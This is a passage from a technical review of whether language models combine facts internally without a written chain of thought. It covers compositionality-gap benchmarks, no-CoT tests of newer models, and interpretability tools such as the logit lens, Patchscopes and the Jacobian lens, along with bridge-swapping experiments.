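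Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Composition Collapse* that the gap reflects unreliable knowledge of individual facts as well as failures to combine them. A model may answer a sub-question correctly in one wording but not in another, which leaves it poorly placed to answer the full question. They therefore count a question only if the model answers every rephrasing of each fact correctly and also answers each sub-question on its own. This excluded 15 to 44% of the cases that the usual method would have counted, and lowered the measured failure rates by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points overall.

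Most of the failures remained. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were about equally accurate on the individual facts, but on the shortest questions one never failed, another failed 12% of the time and the third failed 47% of the time. These rates come from only 17 to 25 questions per model. Each question was about which of two events came first. Neither date depends on the other, so the questions test whether a model can combine two facts, but not whether it can use one fact to find the next.

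Models do much better when they work through the steps in writing. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a chain of thought cut the failures to between a third and a fifth of their original number. Meng and colleagues selected questions that Gemma had got wrong despite answering both sub-questions correctly, then led it through the sub-questions before asking for the final answer. Its average F1 rose from 7.2 to 39.8. So Gemma could often combine the facts, but didn't when it had to answer at once.

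Even a gap that survives all these checks doesn't mean the model took no steps. A model that gets from Dallas to Texas but then fails to find the capital is scored the same as one that never gets to Texas. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies of models' hidden states, which often contained the bridge entity even though the higher layers didn't use it. Khandelwal and Pavlick also found the opposite case, in which a model gave the birth year of a film's director but they could find no trace of the director inside it.

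### Answers that a model may have memorised

With language models that answer from memory, the main worry is that they may use a remembered link between subject and answer, like the one between Dallas and Austin, instead of working through the steps.

SOCRATES, a test set from 2025, tries to exclude such cases by dropping any question whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training text. This rule would exclude a question about Dallas and Austin, since some training documents almost certainly mention both. The test set keeps questions that join facts from unrelated areas, such as which country hosted the Olympics in the year an actress was born. Its score, called latent composability, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without a chain of thought, counting only questions whose separate facts it gets right. The compositionality gap is the remaining share,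 so a score of 80% corresponds to a gap of 20%.

The best models reached 80% when the bridge was a country but only 5% when it was a year. Yu and colleagues cite this as evidence that success varies with the type of entity even when a model knows the facts. The 80% result is some of the best behavioural evidence that language models can combine facts internally, since the most obvious alternative, that they remembered a link between subject and answer, is unlikely. The 5% result makes it hard to argue that they use one general procedure for two-hop questions. The models also formed a readable representation of the bridge more often on the types of question they did well on, which fits the idea that they were using it.

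The filter is imperfect because developers rarely publish their training data, so the makers of a test can only estimate what appeared together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, conclude from earlier work that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of models' success on ordinary two-hop questions. They add that such huge collections are too hard to search for a firmer conclusion. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching models invented facts, which cannot have appeared in the original training data. But Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial set-ups carry the opposite risk of spurious failures, because a model may be unable to combine facts it learned in an unusual way even if it can combine ordinary ones.

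### Longer chains and newer models

Another way to make memorised answers unlikely is to connect facts through arbitrary numbers. For example, people are unlikely to have written about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. In January 2026, without a chain of thought, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such questions with two hops and 34% with three. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. Always giving the most likely answer to a type of question would have scored below 5%. With four hops, every model scored at or near chance.

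Users cannot switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so the test had to suppress it indirectly, and there is a small chance that some reasoning went unseen. Gemini's scores also depended on filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without filler, it got 46% on two hops and 18% on three. The numbers add no information about rubidium or the Nobel Prize, but each extra token gives the model another set of hidden states to compute with. Some steps may therefore have run from token to token as well as up through the layers, so the chain a model can manage within a single token's layers may be shorter than the scores with filler suggest.

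#### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared facts recalled from memory with facts given in the prompt. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as the year of birth of the director of *Jaws*. In one condition, models had to recall the facts, and a chain counted only if the model could answer every link separately. In another, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, so that models could not rely on memory, and mixed in sixteen other chains with the same relations. Models had to answer immediately, with reasoning switched off.

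The three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered 100% of two-fact questions correctly when the facts were in the prompt, and at least 94% of three-fact questions. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they answered 37 to 64% of two-fact questions correctly, and no more than 12% of questions with four or more facts. Missing knowledge can't explain these failures, because the models knew every fact in the chain.

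The memory scores may even be too high. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours in the chain, but this filter is weaker than the one used for SOCRATES. A page about *Jaws* could easily mention when Steven Spielberg was born, even if Wikidata doesn't link the film directly to that date.

Putting the facts in the prompt probably helps partly because a model can begin combining them as it reads. If the text has already introduced one link, the hidden states for the next can draw on it before the question arrives, as they could in the Emily story. A model answering from memory has no such text. Even with the facts in the prompt, though, accuracy was low on longer chains. With six facts, Kimi was right 29% of the time and the other two models were at chance.

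When the facts in the prompt used real names, scores on six-hop questions rose to between 36% and 71%. The models may have supplemented the prompt with memory, as Detkov and colleagues suggest, but they could also have guessed from familiar associations with those names.

The number of hops alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a random network of 50 to 60 points, written as a list of connections, and asked for any point exactly two connections away from a given one. The same three models answered correctly only 9 to 40% of the time. This task requires a model to explore several branches and rule out direct neighbours, whereas in a chain of facts each entity leads to exactly one other.

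Models can fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three. Every model scored above 99% when asked about one of the first three people. When asked about one of the others, most models scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. The ability seems to develop late in training and at large scale, which would explain why the much bigger models in *ImplicitHop* combine two facts in a prompt so easily.

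#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised these limits considerably. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on Think Fast, a June 2026 collection of tasks that models must do without a chain of thought. One task is an n-hop lookup, in which each lookup leads to the next. Astra did much better than earlier models on this and other sequential tasks.

The overall result is a time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but this estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly the whole collection. Think Fast, using models up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

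Astra's design may be part of the reason. It is a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through some of the same layers more than once, so it could have several chances to look up a fact.

A series of newly written questions shows where Astra begins to fail. In every question, the last steps are to find the inventor a capital's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how they identify the capital.

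| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of correct answers over 20 or 50 attempts at one question, so the results describe four questions, not a whole class. Astra's accuracy falls with every added link, as we would expect if the answer depends on resolving each one. If Astra had a shortcut to the element from the words "airport" and "inventor", how the question described Belgrade wouldn't matter much. However, the questions also get longer and harder to parse as links are added.

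The scores don't show the order in which Astra resolves the links. It could start from Einstein and work forward to the element, as a person probably would. But only four national capitals lie on the Danube, so a network that handles many things at once could look up the airports of all four before determining which capital is farthest downstream. Both orders would produce the same answer, and an extra link could make either more likely to fail.

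## Tracing the intermediate answer through the layers

A correct answer from GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether the model identified Belgrade before it looked up an airport. To find out, researchers have to search the hidden states for the intermediate answer and note the layer where it appears. An ordinary probe is badly suited to this because it assigns labels from a fixed list, and the intermediate answer can be almost any person, place or thing. Two other tools use a language model's existing ability to turn hidden states into words.

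### The logit lens

To predict the next word, a language model takes the last token's hidden state from the top layer and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, known as a logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the same final step to a hidden state from a lower layer, as if the network ended there:

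$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, $\text{norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. If the lens gives "Texas" a high probability at layer 20 after the words "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", it has detected the bridge. The lens needs no training. It can work because the layers all add to one residual stream, so a hidden state from the middle of the network may already be partly in the format that the output step uses.

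*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable. In one example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. One possible reason is that different layers represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning to translate each layer's representation into the last layer's.

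The logit lens also shows only candidates for the next word. After "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", the next word is probably "is", so the hidden state could represent Stevie Wonder clearly even if the lens gives his name a low score.

### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) has the model generate a text description of a hidden state. Most two-hop studies use one particular form of this procedure.

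1. Run the model on the question and record the hidden state of one token at one layer.
2. Start a second run on a prompt that sets a pattern of names and descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. At a chosen layer of this second run, replace the hidden state of "x" with the recorded one.
4. Let the run continue and see what the model writes.

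Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied this to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna. The model described a country in the United Kingdom when given the hidden state from layer 1 or 2, the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales when given the one from layer 5, and Diana herself when given the one from layer 6. The hidden state for "Wales" evidently contained information from more of the preceding words at each stage.

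The logit lens is the special case of Patchscopes in which the hidden state goes straight to the top layer. Patchscopes can also insert it near the bottom, where the remaining layers process it further. This makes the tool more sensitive, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that those layers can add information of their own. For example, a hidden state that represents only Dallas might lead the model to write about Texas, because they recalled that Dallas is in Texas. However, the new prompt leaves out the original question, so the layers can't draw any more information from it.

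Both tools are weakest in early layers. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to read the model's next word from its hidden states, every method did worse in the first ten layers, where the network is still combining the words of the input. Claims about whether the bridge or the answer comes first often depend on these layers.

### Recalling Stevie Wonder

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to three sizes of Llama 2, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. For example, in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the intermediate answer, or bridge, is Stevie Wonder, and the final answer is his mother, Lula.

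For the first hop, the researchers checked whether the description "the singer of 'Superstition'" made the model recall Stevie Wonder. They compared the original prompt with one about the singer of "Thriller" and one about "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model recalls Wonder, the original prompt should give the first token of his name a higher probability at the end of the description than the other two do.

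For the second hop, they changed the hidden state $h$ slightly, in the direction that most increases this recall:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\nabla_h\,\text{recall}(h)$$

If the model uses the bridge, its predictions should move towards those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer; chance would give 50%.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
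|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Recall is higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| More recall moves the predictions the right way | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models were better at recalling the bridge, but no better at using it. Results also varied widely by question type. For prompts about the president of a country identified by its anthem, both tests succeeded more than 80% of the time in every model.

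The second test is generous because any movement in the right direction counts. In the smallest model, up to 46% of prompts passed both tests, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But if the two tests were independent, their pass rates of 71% and 64% would produce an overlap of about 45%, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones.

These results also don't support a particular order of sub-tasks. In the smallest model, recall was higher than with another song most often at the last layer, where no other token can use it. The lens's poor performance in lower layers may explain this late peak. The study is good evidence that models often represent the bridge, but weaker evidence that they use it.

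### First John Lennon, then Yoko Ono

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that models work through sub-tasks in sequence. It uses 82,020 two-hop queries built from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Here the intermediate answer, or bridge, is John Lennon, and the final answer is Yoko Ono.

To remove shortcuts, they dropped a query if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) uses a stricter filter for its SOCRATES test set, which would probably exclude this query because many texts mention Ono alongside the song.

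They then used Patchscopes at the last token of the description ("Imagine") and the last token of the prompt ("is"). For the queries each model answered correctly (between 172 and 656 per model), the table gives the share in which Patchscopes found each name and the average layer at which it first did so.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge at "Imagine" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
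| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In all six models, the intermediate answer became readable in earlier layers, on average, than the final answer. Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers work out the intermediate answer, middle layers pass it to the last token, and later layers use it to find the final answer.

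To check the middle stage, they stopped the last token from attending to "Imagine" in seven neighbouring layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They also looked for the bridge at the last token. At least one method detected information passing between the two tokens in 78 to 97% of the correctly answered queries. But blocking attention cuts off everything stored at "Imagine", including the song's title, so a changed answer doesn't show that the last token was receiving information about John Lennon.

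The order also depends on which tokens one compares. At the last token alone, the answer appeared before the bridge in three of the six models. In Llama 3 70B, the answer (such as Yoko Ono) became readable there at layer 30.7 on average, and the bridge (such as John Lennon) only at layer 35.2. This doesn't contradict the proposed sequence, since the last token could use the information stored at "Imagine" without representing Lennon in a form that Patchscopes can decode. But it means that the sequence is visible only when the bridge and the answer are read from different tokens.

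### Sending a late result back

Biran and colleagues' title refers to their explanation of why models fail even when they can retrieve both facts. Suppose the layers best able to retrieve the name of Lennon's wife are around layer 12, but the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 20. The second hop then has to rely on later layers, which may not hold the fact.

They tested this with back-patching. They recorded a token's hidden state at a later layer $\ell_s$, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the recorded state at the same token in an earlier layer $\ell_t$:

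$$h^{(\ell_t)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell_s)}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s$$

The late result then passes through the earlier layers a second time. This second pass produced the right answer in 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and which token was patched. In the four Llama models, patching the last token worked more often than patching the end of the description.

These rates overstate how easily a failure can be repaired, because a query counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has almost 500 pairs, so some attempts would succeed by luck, and the rates include those successes along with real repairs. Biran and colleagues say back-patching isn't a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

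More direct evidence on lateness is mixed. The bridge appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models (by three layers in Llama 3 8B) and slightly earlier in the other two.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already tried a similar repair on 46 questions in Vicuna. For a question about the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic, they took the hidden state at the end of the company's description and inserted it where the company's name would follow "The current CEO of". Accuracy across the questions rose from 20% to 50%, again with the best pair of layers for each question.

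With a different wording, a model may give the intermediate answer instead of the final one. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) used prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold and the bridge is Mozart's mother, Maria. In 568 cases involving only people, Llama 2 7B favoured the right answer 52.3% of the time and the bridge 42.4% of the time. At the word "mother", the model has not yet processed "spouse", so its upper layers are predicting "Maria". When the last token later draws on that hidden state, Maria becomes a candidate answer. Leopold becomes more likely too, but often not by enough to overtake Maria.

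Yu and colleagues see this as partial support for the idea that models hop too late, because the information about Maria arrives at around layer 28, after most of the layers that could use it. It also shows that a strong representation of the bridge can lead a model to give the intermediate answer as the final one, even after using it.

### Tasks with two different steps

Evidence for a sequence also comes from tasks that combine different skills. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, built 15 two-step tasks and tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts per task. In one task, the model sees five examples and then has to turn "fast" into "Slow", which means finding the opposite and capitalising it. In another, it has to turn "France" into "paris", the capital city in lower case.

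The researchers first blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards. As they started the block at higher layers, the models went from giving the result of one step, such as "slow", to giving the complete answer. The models therefore seem to pick up the two rules from the examples at different layers.

Next, they tested whether the network represents each rule separately. They averaged the last token's hidden state over 100 prompts for a combined task and inserted the average into a prompt for one of the steps, without examples. They scored the benefit as follows:

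$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the inserted state} - \text{accuracy without help}}{\text{accuracy with examples} - \text{accuracy without help}}$$

A strength of 1 means that the inserted state helped as much as examples did. The highlighted average for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.66, comes from six of the tasks. The average over all 15 is about 0.60, and individual values vary widely. When the task was to name a landmark's country in French, the strength was 0.93 for finding the country and 0.02 for translating. So there is good evidence of a separate, reusable representation for some steps and almost none for others.

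Finally, they used the logit lens to follow the intermediate and final answers at the last token. In the task with capital cities, "Paris" ranked highly in the middle layers and "paris" overtook it later. Using one tool at one token makes the order easier to interpret than in two-hop studies. But the lens shows candidates for the next word, and "Paris" is the more usual spelling, so the middle layers may have held an early candidate for the output rather than an intermediate result that later layers used. This explanation is less plausible for tasks where the two answers are different kinds of thing, such as choosing the last country in a list and naming its capital.

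A much larger model shows a similar order in arithmetic. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that when DeepSeek V3 solved small systems of equations in a single pass, the operands appeared in earlier layers and the answer in later ones.

### London before Jane Austen

By early 2026, the standard account had become that models work in stages. In their survey, Pan and colleagues describe this process as a chain of thought spread across the network's layers. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence came mainly from two-hop questions and artificial data. They tested the account on MQuAKE, a dataset with questions of up to four hops, using GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B.

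Answering the invented question "What is the capital of the country containing the birthplace of the author of *Emma*?" takes four hops, from *Emma* to Jane Austen, then to Steventon, the United Kingdom and London. If each hop starts only after the previous one finishes, Austen should become readable first in the model's layers and London last.

Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes as Biran and colleagues did. They looked for the first bridge at the last token of the subject (here *Emma*) and for the answer at the last token of the question. They included only questions where the model got both the full question and each individual fact right. The results for Llama 3 were as follows.

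| Question length | First bridge, average layer | Answer, average layer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37% |
| Three hops | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46% |
| Four hops | 5.61 | 4.24 | 70% |

On four-hop questions, the answer became readable more than a layer before the first bridge, a pattern Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. The averages show no inversion on two-hop questions, which agrees with the earlier work. GPT-J's averages show no inversion for any number of hops. On its 42 four-hop questions, the first bridge appeared at layer 5.37 on average and the answer at layer 9.47.

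On four-hop questions, Llama 3's intermediate and final answers appeared in reverse order at the last token of the question. The final answer appeared at layer 4.24, the third intermediate answer at layer 6.08, the second at 13.18 and the first at 19.43.

If the readings are right, they rule out a simple chain in these cases, because the model can't have used "Austen" to reach "London" at layer 4 if "Austen" isn't available anywhere until layer 5.

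### Recall and extraction

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve many related facts at once and later attention layers select the relevant one. Recall can proceed through successive layers at a single token, as when *Emma* leads to Austen and then England. Recall can also depend on the words read so far. By the end of the question, "capital", "country" and the title of an English novel may together suggest London before the model has computed where Austen was born. Liu and colleagues compare this early signal to human intuition.

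They describe the final prediction as a mixture of routes:

$$P(\text{answer}) \approx P(\text{hops}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(e_i \mid e_{i-1}, r_i) + P(\text{direct})\, P(\text{answer} \mid \text{direct}) + \dots$$

The first term is the chance of going hop by hop, multiplied by the chance that every hop succeeds, and the second is the direct association. If each hop succeeds 80% of the time, two hops both succeed 64% of the time and four hops all succeed 41% of the time. If the direct association stays equally reliable, it will matter more on questions with more hops, which would explain why inversion becomes more common. Liu and colleagues don't estimate how much weight real models give to each route, so the formula illustrates their account but doesn't test it.

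The paper tests whether the early signal affects the answer by taking hidden states from a run in which noise distorted the subject and putting them, one at a time, into a normal run. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing states at the subject. In Llama 3, replacing states at the last tokens had much less effect than replacing them at the subject. This is somewhat at odds with the readings, because Llama 3 is the model whose averages show inversion. Its early answer may be readable but have little influence on its final answer.

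### Can the readings establish an order?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes sometimes produces random text when it reads an early layer, which may happen to contain a common name. Looking for the first layer at which a name appears makes a false hit more likely. If each layer had an independent 10% chance of a false hit, 41% of questions would have at least one within the first five layers. Random text is also far more likely to mention London than Steventon. If long chains tend to end in well-known places, false hits would make the answer seem to arrive early.

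Liu and colleagues therefore filtered the outputs by their similarity to the question. Mild filters changed little, so the paper reports two strict ones that discard 90% of the outputs, either across the whole dataset or question by question. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer's lead shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 with one filter and 0.78 with the other. The order is still inverted, but a lead of 0.17 layers gives the argument little support.

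Averages can also give the wrong order, because the bridge and the answer may be readable in different sets of questions. Suppose the bridge appears at layer 2 in one question and layer 12 in another, and the answer appears two layers later in each. In a third question, only the answer is readable, at layer 1. The bridge's average layer is then 7 and the answer's is 6.3, although the bridge came first in both questions where both were readable.

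The figures for individual questions in the last column of the table avoid this. They cover only questions in which both names were readable, 116 of the 275 in the four-hop case. In those 116, the answer came first far more often than the bridge, so averaging alone can't explain the inversion. The two-hop average also leaves out many exceptions, since the answer came first in more than a third of the two-hop questions covered. A false early hit on the answer still counts as an inversion, so noise remains a problem.

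Even an accurate reading shows when a name is first decodable, which may not be when the model first computes it. The logit lens adds no further processing, but it tends to place the name too late because it can miss information that isn't yet in the format of the output. Patchscopes can find such information, but it tends to place the name too early because it may finish a calculation that the original run had only begun. For example, a hidden state at layer 4 might contain little more than "*Emma*" and "capital". If it is inserted at an early layer of the second run, it passes through almost the whole network again, which may be enough to produce London.

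This objection applies equally to the evidence for a sequence. Biran and colleagues inserted each hidden state at every layer of the second run, sampled three descriptions per insertion, and counted the bridge as present if any description named it. For a model with 32 layers, that is nearly 100 chances per reading. John Lennon may have become readable early at "Imagine" because the second run identified him. The layer where the bridge first appears also depends on the questions. Both studies used Patchscopes on Llama 3 8B with two-hop questions, but the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 in one and 4.6 in the other.

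Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, also found little sign that models work through hops one after another, using a method that didn't rely on reading names. They skipped individual layers in a model and measured how much this changed what later layers computed for later tokens. They then averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers with larger effects. If every extra hop needed further layers, this average should rise with the number of hops, but on MQuAKE it stayed about the same.

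They also replaced the hidden states of single tokens with an uninformative average. In an arithmetic example, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network. A model working step by step should have needed the later numbers through more layers. They called the two-hop example "somewhat less clear". These results count against the idea that the model uses a fixed block of layers for each hop, but they would look the same if the model failed to combine facts on longer questions.

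### What holds on either account

On both accounts, models often represent the bridge without writing it down. Biran and colleagues tested six models with Patchscopes and found the bridge at the end of the description in 46 to 75% of correctly answered queries. In some of these cases the second run may have completed the recall, but the hidden state must still have contained enough to identify the bridge.

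On two-hop questions, the bridge also became readable at the subject before the answer did at the last token, on average, in all six of those models and in both of Liu and colleagues' models. This order is only a tendency, and the exceptions in Llama 3 are too common to dismiss as outliers.

Researchers also agree that the final answer is selected late, at the last token. In Llama 2 13B, the updates that moved the predicted word into first place came at around layer 32 or 33 of 40. Biran and colleagues found that these updates came more often from the small networks that process each token separately than from attention, but Liu and colleagues emphasise attention.

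Back-patching, which copies a late hidden state into an earlier layer, doesn't show which account is right. It might give the model another chance to complete the second hop, as Biran and colleagues argue, or it might strengthen the early recall of the answer, as Liu and colleagues argue. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to change the bridge inside the model, for example by replacing John Lennon with Paul McCartney.

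## Changing the intermediate answer inside the model

If a model finds the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" by first identifying the performer as John Lennon, replacing its internal representation of Lennon with one of Paul McCartney should make it name McCartney's wife, Nancy Shevell. Replacing the intermediate answer is a better test than deleting it, because deletion might stop the model from answering "Yoko Ono" just by damaging its hidden states, but random damage would almost never produce "Nancy Shevell".

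### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin". To see how it reached this answer, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which parts of the model influenced which others as it produced the answer.

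Most single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them a poor starting point for such a diagram, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the small networks that process each token separately. The substitute has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them and grouped similar ones by hand. The diagram shows how strongly each group raises or lowers the activity of the others, and it has extra nodes for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.

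In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital features raise the probability of "Austin". But the graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the shortcut and the two-step route both operate on the same question.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named the capitals of other states, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals. Claude therefore seems to work out the place and the kind of answer separately, and working out the kind of answer looks much like question type classification.

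To find features for California, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with other places also worked, though some that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

An association between Dallas and Austin can't produce "Sacramento", so this result is direct evidence that Claude can use the intermediate answer. It doesn't show how much the intermediate answer contributed to the original output. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is more drastic than switching it off. If they had only switched off the features for Texas, the association between Dallas and Austin might have been enough to produce "Austin".

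It also doesn't show how often Claude works this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their examples from these successes and describe them as existence proofs.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues published a larger test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

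A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in a final hidden state changes when someone slightly changes each number in an earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over token positions and a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

In this formula, $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $t'$ is the same token or any later one. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's own output step:

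$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the hidden state unchanged. Counting effects on later tokens helps with bridges because they are rarely the next word. Averaging over many texts helps separate the bridge from the answer. In a question about state capitals, a stronger representation of Texas makes "Austin" more likely, but across a thousand unrelated texts it should mostly make "Texas" more likely.

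The tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's output, separates the bridge from the answer less clearly than the Jacobian lens does. On one question with Mars as the bridge and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The choice of tool can therefore make an answer seem to appear before its bridge, and this may also have affected the Patchscopes readings used as evidence for layer-order inversion.

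The lens gives every word in the vocabulary a direction $v$ at each layer, which makes it possible to exchange one concept for another. To replace a spider with an ant, the researchers split the hidden state into an amount of each and a remainder $r$, then exchange the two amounts:

$$h = c_{\text{spider}}\,v_{\text{spider}} + c_{\text{ant}}\,v_{\text{ant}} + r$$

$$h' = c_{\text{ant}}\,v_{\text{spider}} + c_{\text{spider}}\,v_{\text{ant}} + r$$

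If a hidden state contains 5 units of spider and 1 of ant, the swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves everything else the same. The researchers do this at every token, across a range of layers.

### From eight legs to six

In the spider example, Claude completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. After "spider" is swapped with "ant", Claude answers "6".

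Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true bridge. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fitted the new bridge became the model's most likely output. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on each of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Such swaps would rarely succeed by chance, whereas the chance rate was 50% in the earlier test on Llama 2 by Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues. The new results are therefore much stronger evidence that models use the bridge.

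A swap could still succeed only because it accidentally swaps the answer too. The direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", and the direction for "ant" a little of "6". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two swaps worked. If the bridge swap worked only because its directions contained some of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the bridge before it has computed the answer.

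*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, considers a related explanation. A model given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" might combine a general quality of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and arrive at Paris, without identifying France as a separate step. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely because of the difference in depth. But in a reproduction on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the bridge on some prompts. Since 17% is a median, Claude could also reach some of its answers this way.

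Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a series of choices between A and B, ending in A. They told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch, then reply with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. When they swapped these representations between the two prompts, Claude's answer reversed in both. A general association like Frenchness can't explain this result, because "switch" isn't generally associated with B. The model must have combined "switch" with the previous choice.

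#### How much of a probe's direction matters

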